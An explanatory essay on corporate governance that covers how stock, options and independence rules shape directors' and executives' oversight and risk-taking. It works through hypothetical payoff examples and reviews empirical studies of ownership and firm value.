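# Director and executive stock ownership, corporate risk-taking and the oversight of AI companies

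## Stock, pay and the people who oversee a company

Most people who run or supervise a large company own some of its stock. A chief executive may hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. A board member usually holds far less, much of it received as pay. Researchers in corporate finance have studied for decades whether owning stock leads people to oversee the company more carefully, and whether it leads them to take more risk with it. These are separate questions, and neither answer settles whether the company is safe for people who own none of its stock, which is a large part of the worry about companies that build AI systems.

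### Who oversees what

Executives, also called officers, run the company from day to day under a chief executive officer (CEO). The shareholders elect a board of directors, which sits above the executives. Formally, the board manages the company. In a large listed company, however, the executives manage it and the board oversees them on the shareholders' behalf, as Bryan, Hwang and colleagues (2000) point out in *Compensation of Outside Directors*. Overseeing means hiring the CEO and dismissing a bad one, setting executives' pay, approving strategy and large commitments, and checking that the company's reports are true.

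An inside director is also an employee, most often the CEO. An outside director is not an employee, and typically has another career and attends a limited number of meetings a year. An outside director may still not be independent of management. For example, one whose law firm bills the company millions has a strong reason to keep the CEO happy. An independent director is an outside director who has no such material tie under stock-exchange rules.

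The New York Stock Exchange requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board and three committees made up only of independent directors (NYSE 2026). The nominating committee finds candidates for the board and oversees the evaluation of the board and management. The compensation committee sets the CEO's goals, judges the results and decides the CEO's pay. The audit committee, which must have at least three members, helps the board oversee the financial statements, compliance with the law, the outside auditor and the company's internal audit. A company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes may skip the independent majority and the first two committees, but not the audit committee.

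### Shares, options and stock units

Companies pay executives and directors in cash and in several kinds of stock. A share is part ownership of the company, and its holder bears the full gain or loss when the share price changes. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share later, usually once the person has served for a set period, so it is like a share that the holder cannot yet sell and may forfeit by leaving. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that price. Stock pay for outside directors grew quickly in the 1990s. Bryan and colleagues cite a 70% rise in outside directors' pay over five years, largely from stock and options.

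A riskier strategy can raise the expected payoff of a stock option without raising the expected share price. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an option allows its holder to buy at $100. If next year's share price is equally likely to be $90 or $110, the option pays nothing or $10, an average of $5. If the company takes more risk and the price is equally likely to be $50 or $150, the option pays nothing or $50, an average of $25. The option holder's expected payoff is five times as large, while the shareholder's is unchanged because the expected share price is $100 in both cases. Economists call the option's payoff convex and the share's payoff linear.

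### Measuring a stake

A person's stake is all the shares, options and stock units they hold in the company. Researchers measure it as a percentage of the company, in dollars, or as a share of the person's wealth, and the choice of measure can reverse which of two people has the larger stake. The three directors compared here are invented. The first is a retired professor who sits on the board of a company worth $50 billion and owns $1 million of its stock, which is half her wealth. The second is a local businessman on the board of a small company, and the third is a billionaire investor on the board of another large one.

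| Director | Value of company | Stock held | Percentage of company | Share of own wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | $50 billion | $1 million | 0.002% | 50% |
| Businessman | $100 million | $500,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Investor | $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% | 1% |

The professor has the smallest stake by percentage, the middle one in dollars and by far the largest as a share of wealth. Which measure is best depends on the situation. If management wastes $1 million of the company's money, the professor loses $20, the investor $400 and the businessman $5,000, so percentage matters for who will bother to stop small-scale waste. Dollars are a better guide for strategic decisions, since one that raises the whole company's value by 1% gains the investor $200,000 and the businessman $5,000. Share of wealth matters if the company collapses, because only the professor would be in serious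 financial trouble.

Two further measures of a stake are delta and vega. Delta is the change in a person's wealth when the share price rises by 1%. Vega is the change in wealth when the volatility of the share price (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) rises by one percentage point. Suppose an executive holds 10,000 options to buy at $100, with five years to run, on a share that trades at $100, pays no dividend and has a volatility of 30%. At an interest rate of 3%, the Black–Scholes formula values the options at about $320,000, with a delta of about $7,100 and a vega of about $7,600. The same $320,000 in ordinary shares has a delta of $3,200 and a vega of roughly zero. An executive with the options therefore gains more than twice as much from a small rise in the share price as one with the shares, and also gains from higher volatility.

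Vega measures only the financial reward. Someone with half her wealth in the company may still dislike volatility, whatever her options are worth.

### Measuring risk

"Risk" also covers several different quantities, and studies of stock ownership use at least six.

- Share-price volatility is easy to compute for any listed company, but it reflects the mood of the market as well as the company's own decisions.
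- Borrowing is debt relative to the value of the company. Debt magnifies shareholders' gains and losses alike.
- Research spending counts as risk because nobody knows in advance whether it will pay. Bryan and colleagues use the same quantity, scaled by the company's market value, as a sign of growth opportunities, so one researcher's risk can be another's opportunity.
- Distance from insolvency compares a company's cushion with the swings in its profits. A common version, the z-score, adds the average return on assets to capital as a percentage of assets and divides the sum by the standard deviation of the return. A bank that earns 1%, holds 8% capital and has a standard deviation of 1.5% scores 6: its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.
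- Crash risk is the tendency of a share to suffer sudden large falls, which researchers often read as a sign that managers held back bad news.
- Failure means bankruptcy, closure by a regulator or a rescue. It is the least ambiguous of the six and also the rarest, so most samples contain little of it.

All six track losses to people with a financial claim on the company. They would reflect a chemical leak that injured the neighbours only to the extent that the company paid for it or investors expected the company to pay.

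### The case for ownership

Adam Smith thought in 1776 that company directors, as "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", would never guard it as partners guard theirs. Systematic evidence on ownership came in 1932, when the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They listed the largest shareholders of big US companies and showed that top managers often held only trivial amounts of stock. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) recounts their conclusion that when managers own a tiny fraction of a company, money they extract from it is "practically clear gain to the persons in control", because other people bear nearly all the loss.

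Berle and Means put their hope in the law rather than in managers owning more stock. The argument for ownership as a remedy comes mainly from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which treats the manager as an agent whom the shareholders, as principals, have hired to make decisions for them. The agent has his own interests, so the arrangement carries agency costs, which Jensen and Meckling define as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the loss from decisions that still go against the principal's interest. A manager who owns the whole firm bears the full cost of everything he wastes. Once he has sold part of it to outsiders, he bears only his own fraction of that cost, and he will run the firm in a way that lowers its total value.

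A manager who owns a fraction *a* of the company and gets a private benefit worth *b* from each dollar he wastes will waste the dollar if *b* is greater than *a*. A needless corporate jet, for example, might give him 10 cents of enjoyment per dollar spent. He buys it if he has a 5% stake, since it costs him 5 cents on the dollar, but not if he has a 20% stake. If he can simply take the company's dollar for himself, however, *b* is a full dollar, and no stake short of the whole company deters him. Ma and Shleifer use this contrast to explain why the two pairs of writers proposed different remedies. Berle and Means worried about self-dealing, which has to be restrained by law, while Jensen and Meckling worried about perks and waste, which a modest stake can discourage.

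The same reasoning applies to the board. Bryan and colleagues stress that outside directors are also agents of the shareholders. A director with nothing at stake gains little from arguing with the CEO, and owning stock gives the director a reason to do so.

The theory has limits, even on its own terms. A manager with a very large holding may become hard to remove, because a takeover bid or shareholder vote against him is unlikely to succeed. Jensen and Meckling also saw that debt gives a manager who owns shares a reason to gamble at the creditors' expense (risk shifting). And the argument concerns only alignment with shareholders. When a decision is good for shareholders but bad for the public, a stake that works as intended encourages the overseer to make it.

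### Independent of whom?

Stock exchanges and audit regulators have reached opposite conclusions about whether an overseer may own stock. NYSE does not regard "even a significant amount of stock, by itself, as a bar" to finding a director independent, because, it says, the concern is independence from management. The tests that disqualify a director all involve other ties. For example, a director fails if the company employed him within the last three years, or if it paid him more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, apart from director's fees and pension. He also fails if he works for a business whose dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. Audit committee members must also meet a federal rule. The exchange does treat stock as relevant for one group, the pay consultants and other advisers hired by a compensation committee.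 Before hiring an adviser, the committee must consider any of the company's stock that the adviser owns, though it may still hire the adviser.

Outside auditors, who certify a company's accounts, may hold almost no investment in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. Under its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if the audit firm, the people the rule covers within it or their immediate families have any direct investment in the client, however small, including stocks, bonds and options. The exceptions are narrow. Someone who inherits the stock or receives it as an unsolicited gift must sell it as soon as practicable, and within 30 days of learning of it and being free to sell. A firm taking on a new client must dispose of any holdings before it signs the engagement or starts work. Small holdings in a diversified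 fund that owns the client's stock are allowed.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, has its own version of the ban. Its *ET Section 100* treats "any direct or material indirect financial interest in the client" as impairing independence. The SEC's ban does not depend on the PCAOB's rule, which may not last. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant said in May that the board does not need independence rules of its own.

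The two approaches are largely compatible because directors and auditors have different jobs. Owning stock aligns a director's interests more with the shareholders' and less with management's, which is what the exchange wants. An auditor certifies figures that the share price depends on, so an auditor who owned shares would profit from flattering ones. The SEC's general standard is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment.

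A disinterested overseer is someone with power over a company whose personal wealth does not depend on its value. An auditor must come close to this with respect to the client's securities; an independent director need not come anywhere near it, and may have most of her savings in the company. (US fund law has its own use of the word. As Mondaq's *Dead Rules Walking* (2026) explains, at least 40% of a regulated fund's board must be "disinterested", a status that turns on the statute's own list of ties.)

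### Why a correlation is not enough

It is hard to tell what stock does to overseers by comparing their stakes with company results, because companies don't assign stakes at random. Bryan and colleagues studied more than 1,700 US companies between 1992 and 1997 and found that those with more growth opportunities gave their outside directors more options, while large companies and regulated ones such as electric utilities gave fewer.

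A researcher who compares young drug developers with electric utilities might find that the drug developers have more volatile share prices and directors who hold more options. This wouldn't show that the options caused the volatility, because drug development is risky whoever sits on the board, and companies in such risky businesses tend to pay in options. Economists call this problem endogeneity. People choose the size of directors' stakes, and whatever led to that choice may also explain the outcome.

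A company's performance can also affect how much stock its directors own. Hambrick and Jackson (2000), whose figures Bryan and colleagues report, found that outside directors of forty high-performing companies held 1.3% of the stock in 1987, compared with 0.1% at poor performers in the same industries. Directors who owned more stock may have overseen their companies better, or directors who could see that their company was doing well may have bought more stock and kept it.

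Researchers can compare companies of similar size and industry, but this accounts only for the differences they can measure. A natural experiment is more convincing. Suppose a new law forces some companies to change how they pay their directors but does not apply to similar companies. The companies' own prospects did not cause the change in their directors' stakes, so any later difference between the two groups is much more likely to be an effect of the stock.

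## How a stake changes the risks an overseer prefers

In theory, owning stock can make an overseer bolder or more cautious. The same person with the same shares may switch from one to the other when her other savings grow. A hypothetical company illustrates why. It has assets of $100 million and owes its lenders $90 million, due in a year. The example ignores interest and taxes.

### Gambling with borrowed money

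The company can follow a safe plan that leaves it worth $100 million when the debt falls due, or a risky plan that leaves it worth $120 million or $70 million with equal odds. Lenders collect first and shareholders keep what remains.

| $ million | Safe plan | Risky plan, good result | Risky plan, bad result | Risky plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| Lenders | 90 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
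| Shareholders | 10 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

The risky plan destroys $5 million of value on average, but it raises the shareholders' expected payoff from $10 million to $15 million. The lenders lose $10 million on average, of which $5 million goes to the shareholders and $5 million is lost.

Shareholders gain from the gamble partly because of limited liability, the rule that they can lose no more than they invested. If they had to cover the $20 million shortfall after a bad result, the risky plan would be worth only $5 million to them on average, and they would choose the safe one. They also gain because the company has debt. Shareholders of a debt-free company would own the whole $100 million under the safe plan and an average of $95 million under the risky one, so they would choose the safe one. With these two plans, shareholders prefer the gamble only when the debt exceeds $80 million.

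This is called risk shifting. Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker on borrowed money with your own liability limited to a very small stake. They also describe shareholders of an indebted company as holding, in effect, an option to buy the company from its lenders by repaying the debt. Like other options, it gains value when the range of outcomes widens. A share's payoff is therefore convex in the value of an indebted company, although it is linear in the share price.

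Jensen and Meckling allowed for lenders who foresee the gamble. Lenders who expect the risky plan will demand a promise of $110 million in return for their $90 million, because they will receive $110 million after a good result and $70 million after a bad one, an average of $90 million. The shareholders now get $10 million or nothing from the risky plan, an average of $5 million, and nothing from the safe one. So they choose the risky plan and end up $5 million worse off on average than if they could have made a believable promise to play safe. The shareholders bear this loss because the lenders still get back $90 million on average.

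Owners therefore have a reason to limit their own choices. They can accept covenants (loan terms that, for example, restrict dividends or further borrowing) or pay an outside auditor to check the accounts. Owners who expect to borrow again also benefit from a good reputation. But Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could fully protect lenders, since they would have to cover most of what the company does, including how risky its projects are. Some risk shifting will remain wherever lenders can't observe the company's plans, can't stop it from changing them, or have little reason to care because someone else, such as a deposit insurer, guarantees their money.

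### A manager with her savings in the company

Shareholders in this example care only about average payoffs, which is reasonable for investors who own small pieces of many companies. Jensen and Meckling cite a finding that spreading money equally over 40 randomly chosen New York stocks removes about 55% of the risk of holding one. Managers are much less diversified and can suffer large losses. In a survey that Jensen and Meckling also cite, the median value of a chief executive's holding in his own company fell from $1.3 million at the end of 1972 to $557,000 a year later.

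Now suppose a manager who owns 1% of the shares makes the decision. Her stake is worth $100,000 under the safe plan, and either $300,000 or nothing under the risky one. If she has logarithmic utility, a standard way to describe risk aversion, a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to her whether she is rich or poor. The sure amount she would accept in place of a gamble with equal odds is then the square root of the product of the two outcomes.

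If her other wealth is $50,000, the safe plan leaves her with $150,000 and the risky plan leaves her with either $350,000 or $50,000. She values that gamble at about $132,000, so she chooses the safe plan. If her other wealth is $1 million, the safe plan leaves her with $1.1 million and the risky plan leaves her with either $1.3 million or $1 million. She values that gamble at about $1.14 million, so she chooses the risky plan. With these two plans, she takes the risk if her other wealth exceeds her $100,000 stake, meaning that less than half of her wealth is in the company. Different plans or a different utility function would change the threshold.

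A larger stake can therefore make an overseer more careful. If the manager with $1 million of other wealth holds 20% of the company instead of 1%, her stake is worth $2 million under the safe plan, giving her $3 million in total. The risky plan leaves her with either $7 million or $1 million, a gamble worth about $2.65 million to her. She switches to the safe plan even though the company and its debts are unchanged. *Corporate Hedging and the Design of Incentive Compensation Contracts* also warns that extra stock or options can make a manager more risk-averse.

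A manager's job has the same effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* explains that managers may take too little risk because bankruptcy would cost them their jobs, or too much because performance pay rewards success. "Too little" here means too little for shareholders. In the example, the cautious manager costs shareholders $5 million by refusing the gamble and saves the lenders $10 million.

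Her caution doesn't always benefit the public, though. Suppose the company has no debt and can choose a plan that leaves it worth either $170 million or $45 million, an average of $107.5 million. The manager with $50,000 of other wealth would refuse this plan too, giving up value and protecting only herself.

### Replacing the shares with options

Shareholders who find their managers too timid can pay them in options. Instead of 1% of the shares, a manager could receive an option to buy 1% of the equity at today's value, assumed to be $10 million, as it is under the safe plan. The option would then be worthless under the safe plan or after a bad result from the risky plan, but a good result would make it worth $200,000 (1% of the $20 million gain). Every manager who likes money would now prefer the risky plan, however risk-averse she is, because she can gain from it and has nothing to lose.

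The option can also set her against the shareholders. If the company has no debt and she holds an option to buy 1% of it at today's $100 million valuation, the original risky plan again gives her $200,000 or nothing. She chooses the plan, although it costs the shareholders $5 million on average and they would have refused it.

Research on hedging formalizes the contrast between shares and options. A gold mining company, for example, can hedge by selling next year's output today at a fixed price, giving up the gain if gold rises to avoid the loss if it falls. Smith and Stulz (1985), in *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*, linked the decision to hedge to how the manager's wealth varies with the company's value. If the relationship is linear and hedging costs nothing, a risk-averse manager will hedge as fully as she can, because hedging removes risk without lowering her average reward.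 If her pay is mildly convex, she leaves some of the risk in place. She stops hedging only if her pay is convex enough to outweigh her risk aversion altogether. Tufano (1996), in *Who Manages Risk?*, found a matching pattern among North American gold mining companies, whose managers hedged more if they held more stock and less if they held more options.

Shareholders might want to use some of this convexity deliberately. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* (Dittmann, Yu and Zhang, 2017) derives the best contract for shareholders who want a risk-averse chief executive both to work hard and to take enough risk. The contract protects her from losses when results are bad, is convex for middling results and flattens out for good ones. Calibrated to 1,707 chief executives, the model fitted real contracts much better than a standard model without risk-taking incentives.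 But the contract is designed to be best for shareholders, not lenders. In the indebted company, the manager's fear of a bad result protected the lenders, and a contract that insures her against bad results removes that protection.

### Why options can also make a manager cautious

The option in the last example had no value to lose. Most executives hold some options that are already worth something, and those behave differently. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse manager who is paid with an option on the assets he controls and can adjust their riskiness continuously until it expires. His reward has the form

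α × max(X − P, 0) + K,

where X is the final value of the assets, P is the strike price (the fixed price at which the option lets him buy), α is the number of options, and K is his cash pay and outside wealth.

When the assets are worth far less than the strike price, the manager gambles. Finishing slightly below the strike is no better for him than finishing at zero, so he accepts lower asset values in those outcomes in exchange for higher values above the strike. In Carpenter's solution, the option ends up either deep in the money (worth a lot) or deep out of it, and the volatility the manager chooses grows without limit as the value of the assets approaches zero.

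The manager's appetite for risk changes once the option is well in the money. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides on the model, explains that when the assets are very valuable, he chooses close to the volatility he would choose if he simply received a share of the profits. In some states he chooses even less than he would for his own account. The option magnifies every swing in the assets, as leverage does, so he compensates by holding safer assets. For the same reason, giving him more options leads him to reduce volatility. The result holds only if he cannot hedge the option privately. If he could, he would sell off the exposure and make the assets as volatile as possible.

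The same effect can occur in the invented company. It again has $90 million of debt, and the manager has $50,000 of other wealth, but she now holds an option to buy 1% of the equity at a price that values all of it at $5 million. The option is worth $50,000 under the safe plan, and she still gambles. If her option covers 4% of the equity at the same price per share, she refuses to gamble.

| Holding | Other wealth | Wealth under safe plan | Wealth under risky plan | Risky plan is worth to her | Choice |
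|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, 1% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 or $50,000 | $132,000 | Safe |
| Shares, 1% | $1 million | $1.1 million | $1.3 million or $1 million | $1.14 million | Risky |
| Shares, 20% | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million or $1 million | $2.65 million | Safe |
| Option on 1%, strike at $10 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 or $50,000 | $112,000 | Risky |
| Option on 1%, strike at $5 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 or $50,000 | $122,000 | Risky |
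| Option on 4%, strike at $5 million | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1.05 million or $50,000 | $229,000 | Safe |

Stephen Ross generalised the objection in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004), showing that no pay schedule makes every manager more willing to take risk. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* cites Ross and Carpenter for the view that options can magnify an undiversified manager's risk aversion. Ross separated three effects of pay on a manager's willingness to take risk. Convexity encourages risk, because an option holder keeps the gains and escapes part of the losses. Options also make each movement in the share price have a larger effect on her wealth, and this magnification discourages risk. Finally, the pay makes her richer or poorer, and the effect of this depends on how her risk aversion changes with wealth; with logarithmic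 utility, for example, richer people accept larger gambles.

Magnification corresponds roughly to delta and convexity to vega, so a large vega alone does not show that an executive wants more risk. Billings, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, add that managers cannot sell their stock options or easily hedge them, so each new grant makes their wealth less diversified.

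Whether an executive with worthless options gambles also depends on what happens to her if the company does badly. In a model by Itamar Drechsler, included in the lecture slides, a fund manager earns a yearly fee and a bonus when the fund passes its previous peak, but loses his job if it falls too far below that peak. As the fund falls, he reduces risk if dismissal comes quickly and his alternatives are poor, but increases it if dismissal is slow and he could easily start again elsewhere. He has no aversion to risk in this model, so his caution comes entirely from wanting to keep the job.

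### Losses that fall on outsiders

Everyone who loses in these examples has a contract with the company. Lenders can charge for a gamble they anticipate, but people who live near a factory usually can't. For example, a debt-free company worth $100 million might be able to take a project with a 99% chance of yielding $110 million and a 1% chance of yielding nothing and doing $5 billion of damage to people outside the company.

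The owners' expected value is 0.99 × $110 million, or $108.9 million, so they gain $8.9 million on average by going ahead. Society also faces a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million, which reduces the expected value to $58.9 million. The project therefore leaves society $41.1 million worse off on average than doing nothing, and it would leave society worse off with any external harm above $890 million.

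The company has no debt, so shareholders and lenders have no conflict. Limited liability still matters because even if a court orders the company to pay for all the harm, a company worth nothing can't pay, and the victims can't pursue the shareholders for the rest. Jensen and Meckling remark that limited liability does not eliminate the basic risk but "merely shifts it". In their analysis, the risk shifts to creditors, who receive a higher interest rate in return, whereas here it shifts to strangers who receive nothing for bearing it.

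A manager whose savings are in the company offers almost no protection either. Suppose the project is offered to the manager who refused the first gamble, who has 1% of the shares and $50,000 of other wealth. Her shares are now worth $1 million, about 95% of everything she owns, and she would lose them all if the project failed. With logarithmic utility, she still accepts. The project is worth about $1.11 million to her, compared with $1.05 million for doing nothing, because a 10% gain is nearly certain and ruin is unlikely. She would refuse only if her other wealth were below about $80. Her fear of loss made her refuse a gamble with even odds, but it is too weak to make her refuse a small probability of disaster, and she does not consider the $5 billion.

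### An overseer with no stake

An overseer who holds no stock ends up with the same wealth whichever plan the company follows, so in this model she is indifferent between plans, even if lenders lose $10 million or outsiders lose $5 billion. Without a stake, she has no reason to approve the harmful project, but she also has no reason to reject it, so her decision has to depend on something outside the model.

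A director may act out of duty, but what duty requires depends on whom she owes it to. If she must maximise the shareholders' wealth, she should approve a project worth $108.9 million to them, but if she owes a duty to the public, she must reject it. Her fee may also influence her. A yearly fee that continues only while the company survives is a weak financial tie to it, and gives her a slight reason to oppose a project with a 1% chance of destroying the company, since the fee doesn't rise if the project succeeds. But if opposing the chief executive gives her more than a 1% chance of losing her seat, the same fee is a reason to approve the project.

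Concern for reputation can also make an overseer either more or less cautious. In a model by Breeden and Viswanathan, managers care mainly about how able other people think they are. A good manager may hedge so that the results reveal her skill, even though hedging lowers the value of the company's equity. A director might similarly worry that a visible failure would damage her reputation for years, while few people would ever hear of a profitable project she blocked. On a board that admires boldness, she might instead worry about seeming too cautious.

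An overseer has to know a project's risks before she can weigh them. She has to read the engineering report to learn that the probability of disaster is 1% rather than zero, and without a stake she has no financial reason to read it. A stake gives her a reason to study the project, but also a reason to approve it.

### When a stake raises or lowers risk

A stake pushes an overseer towards the riskier plan under these conditions:

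- The company has a lot of debt, and its lenders can't prevent a change of plan or have a guarantee from someone else. Without debt, ordinary shares give her no reason to take a gamble that lowers the company's value.
- The stake is a small part of her wealth, so that she judges the gamble much as a diversified shareholder would.
- She holds options that would be worth little or nothing under the safe plan, or she can privately hedge the ones she has.
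- She would keep her job after a bad result, or quickly find another as good.

It pushes her towards the safer plan under others:

- Shares make up much of her wealth, and the gamble has a substantial chance of wiping them out.
- She has many options that are already well in the money and that she can't sell or hedge.
- Failure would cost her a job she could not replace, or a pension and deferred pay that the company owes her (inside debt). Doukas and Mandal group inside debt and cash pay with shares as rewards that make risk-averse managers more conservative.

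Harm to outsiders changes the incentive from owning shares only through what it costs the company in damages, fines or lost customers. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of her shares.

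## Whether managers and directors who own stock oversee better

Agency theory predicts that managers waste less when they own more of the company, and that directors who own stock challenge the managers more. Outsiders can rarely see either, so most researchers have instead looked at what investors will pay for the company. Their usual measure is Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's shares and debt divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. A company with $1 billion of factories and inventory that investors value at $1.2 billion has a Q of 1.2. Good management raises Q, but so do patents, brands and monopoly power, and it is hard to separate their effects.

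### Managers' stakes and company value

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, compared 371 of the largest US industrial companies in 1980. They measured the total percentage of stock held by each company's board members, including executives on the board. The average board held 10.6% and the median board 3.4%. They estimated how Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, varied with the board's stake among companies of similar size, debt, research spending, advertising and industry. They allowed the relationship to change at stakes of 5% and 25%.

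Up to 5% board ownership, each additional percentage point was associated with a Q about 0.062 higher. For a company with $1 billion of physical assets, that is $62 million of extra market value. Between 5% and 25%, each point was associated with a Q 0.016 lower, so a company whose board owned 25% had about the same Q as one whose board owned almost nothing. Above 25%, Q rose again, but only by 0.008 per point.

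Morck and colleagues explained the reversal by entrenchment, meaning that managers with large holdings become hard to remove. They cite earlier research that found no successful hostile takeovers where insiders owned more than 30%. On this explanation, managers become steadily more secure as their stake grows from 5% to 25%, and the harm from that security outweighs the benefit of their larger financial interest. By 25% they are about as secure as they can be, so owning more stock only helps. Voting power can't fully explain entrenchment, since a 5–10% stake is rarely enough to win a shareholder vote. Founders, for example, may be entrenched regardless of how much they own, and older companies run by a member of the founding family did have a lower Q.

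The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Theory gave little guidance about where the slope should change, and Morck and colleagues chose 5% and 25% mostly because those points fitted the data best. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) objected that a gradual change in managers' interests should produce a smooth curve rather than a zigzag. They also pointed out that the pattern did not hold when profit replaced Q, since only the rise up to 5% was then statistically significant.

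McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional evidence on equity ownership and corporate value*, fitted a smooth curve to larger samples of companies listed in New York. As insiders' ownership increased, company value rose over most of the range and then fell slightly. Hermalin and Weisbach looked only at stock held by present and former chief executives on the board, and found that value rose twice and fell twice as those holdings increased.

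| Study | Companies | Stakes at which value rises | Stakes at which value falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues | 371 large industrial companies, 1980 | 0–5%, and slowly above 25% | 5–25% |
| McConnell and Servaes | 1,173 listed companies, 1976 | 0–49% | Above 49% |
| McConnell and Servaes | 1,093 listed companies, 1986 | 0–38% | Above 38% |
| Hermalin and Weisbach | New York Stock Exchange companies, five years between 1971 and 1983 | 0–1% and 5–20% | 1–5% and above 20% |

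If insiders own 15% of a company, buying more is associated with a lower company value in the first study and a higher one in the other two.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from which companies each researcher studied. Basu, Paeglis and Toffanin (2020), in *Insider ownership and firm value*, collected insiders' stakes by hand for nearly all listed US companies outside finance and utilities in 2004, 2009 and 2014, and re-ran the best-known studies on them. When they applied the method of Morck and colleagues to the Fortune 500, they found no clear relation between ownership and value below 25% ownership, and a decline in value above it. When they applied it to all the companies, value fell with ownership up to 25% and showed no clear relation after that. In general, samples of large companies tended to show value rising and then falling as ownership increased, and samples that included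 many small companies tended to show the reverse. No single curve describes companies in general, so none of them should be used to determine the best stake for a particular company.

### Comparing each company with itself

Even a stable curve would not show that stock improves management. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999), in *Understanding the determinants of managerial ownership*, give three examples of how a misleading correlation could arise:

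- The owners of one company can monitor its managers unusually cheaply. They need to give the managers less stock, and the company is worth more because less is wasted. A comparison with other companies would suggest that stock lowers value.
- Another company's assets are mostly know-how. Its managers are hard to monitor, so the owners give them more stock. Its Q is also high, because know-how counts in the market value but hardly at all in the accounting value of the assets. Here stock would appear to raise value.
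- A third company faces little competition. Its owners use stock to replace the discipline that competitors would otherwise provide, and its market power makes it more valuable. Again stock would get the credit.

Researchers can't measure most of these features directly. But if the features stay roughly constant over time, researchers can remove their influence by testing whether a company's value rises when its managers' stake does, instead of comparing it with other companies. Economists call this a fixed-effects estimate.

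Himmelberg and colleagues followed 600 randomly chosen US companies from 1982 to 1992, though many dropped out, mainly because of mergers. When they compared companies with each other, they found a pattern much like the one in the 1988 study, with Q about 0.047 higher for each percentage point of ownership up to 5%. When they compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its size, investment and other measurable features, the estimate fell to 0.016 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The relation at higher levels of ownership was not statistically distinguishable from zero either.

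This result is weaker evidence against stock ownership than it may look. The standard error on the 0.016 is about 0.017, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.05, which includes both zero and the original 0.047. Managers' stakes usually change slowly, so comparing each company with itself over time could easily miss a real effect. Errors in the ownership data can also push such an estimate towards zero, although Himmelberg and colleagues saw little sign of this in their data.

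They also used company size and share-price volatility as instruments, meaning variables assumed to affect managers' stakes but to have no other connection with the company's value. The positive relation returned and was large, but it disappeared again when they also compared each company with itself. They called the evidence tentative because the instruments were weak. I doubt it deserves much weight, since investors may well value small or volatile companies differently for reasons unrelated to who owns the stock.

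Causation may also run from value to ownership. Himmelberg and colleagues report that Kole (1996) found evidence of this and that their own data are consistent with it, but they put more weight on company features that affect both value and ownership.

### Why a missing correlation is also hard to read

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1983 that there should be no useful correlation between managers' stakes and company performance. If every company has already given its managers the stake that suits it best, stakes will differ because companies' needs differ, but no company could gain by changing its own. Similarly, if doctors have prescribed each patient the right dose of a drug, patients on high doses may be no healthier than patients on low ones, even if the drug is keeping all of them alive.

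The same reasoning can also explain a correlation between ownership and value. *Structural Models and Endogeneity in Corporate Finance* models companies that differ in how productive their assets and managers are, and that each choose the size and managerial incentives that maximise their value. The model produces the familiar hump-shaped relation between ownership and Q, even though no manager in it owns too much or too little stock. The hump that McConnell and Servaes found therefore need not be a sign of entrenchment.

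Companies may not choose so well. A founder may own 40% because he never sold, not because anyone thought 40% was best. But we still can't learn much from the correlation or its absence about what would happen if a company changed its managers' stakes. To learn that, it helps to look at what overseers do.

### Outside directors and the dismissal of chief executives

Outside directors are closer to pure overseers than executives are. Morck and colleagues separated the stakes of each company's two most senior officers from those of the rest of the board, and found similar patterns for both groups. For stakes of up to 5%, each additional percentage point held by the rest of the board was associated with a Q 0.043 higher, compared with 0.040 for the officers. Both estimates were only marginally significant, and the rest of the board included a few junior executives.

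A tiny percentage of a large company can still be worth millions of dollars. *Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover* (Bhagat, Carey and Elson, 1999) therefore measured outside directors' holdings in dollars, using data on US companies from 1992 to 1996. It found that directors with larger holdings were more likely to replace the chief executive of a poorly performing company, and that companies performed better where directors held more stock.

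Dismissal of the chief executive is in some ways a better test of oversight than company value. The board itself makes the decision, which is unpleasant, and directors who owe their seats to the chief executive have reason to put it off. A link between directors' stock ownership and dismissals is also harder to explain by reverse causation, because a dismissal this year can't have caused the directors to own more stock last year.

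Bhagat and Bolton (2008), in *Corporate governance and firm performance*, used later data and again found that directors who owned more stock in dollars were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that ownership, governance, borrowing and performance all affect one another. Greater director ownership was associated with better operating performance in the same year and afterwards, but it did not predict higher stock returns. This is the expected result if investors can see how much stock directors own and the share price already reflects it.

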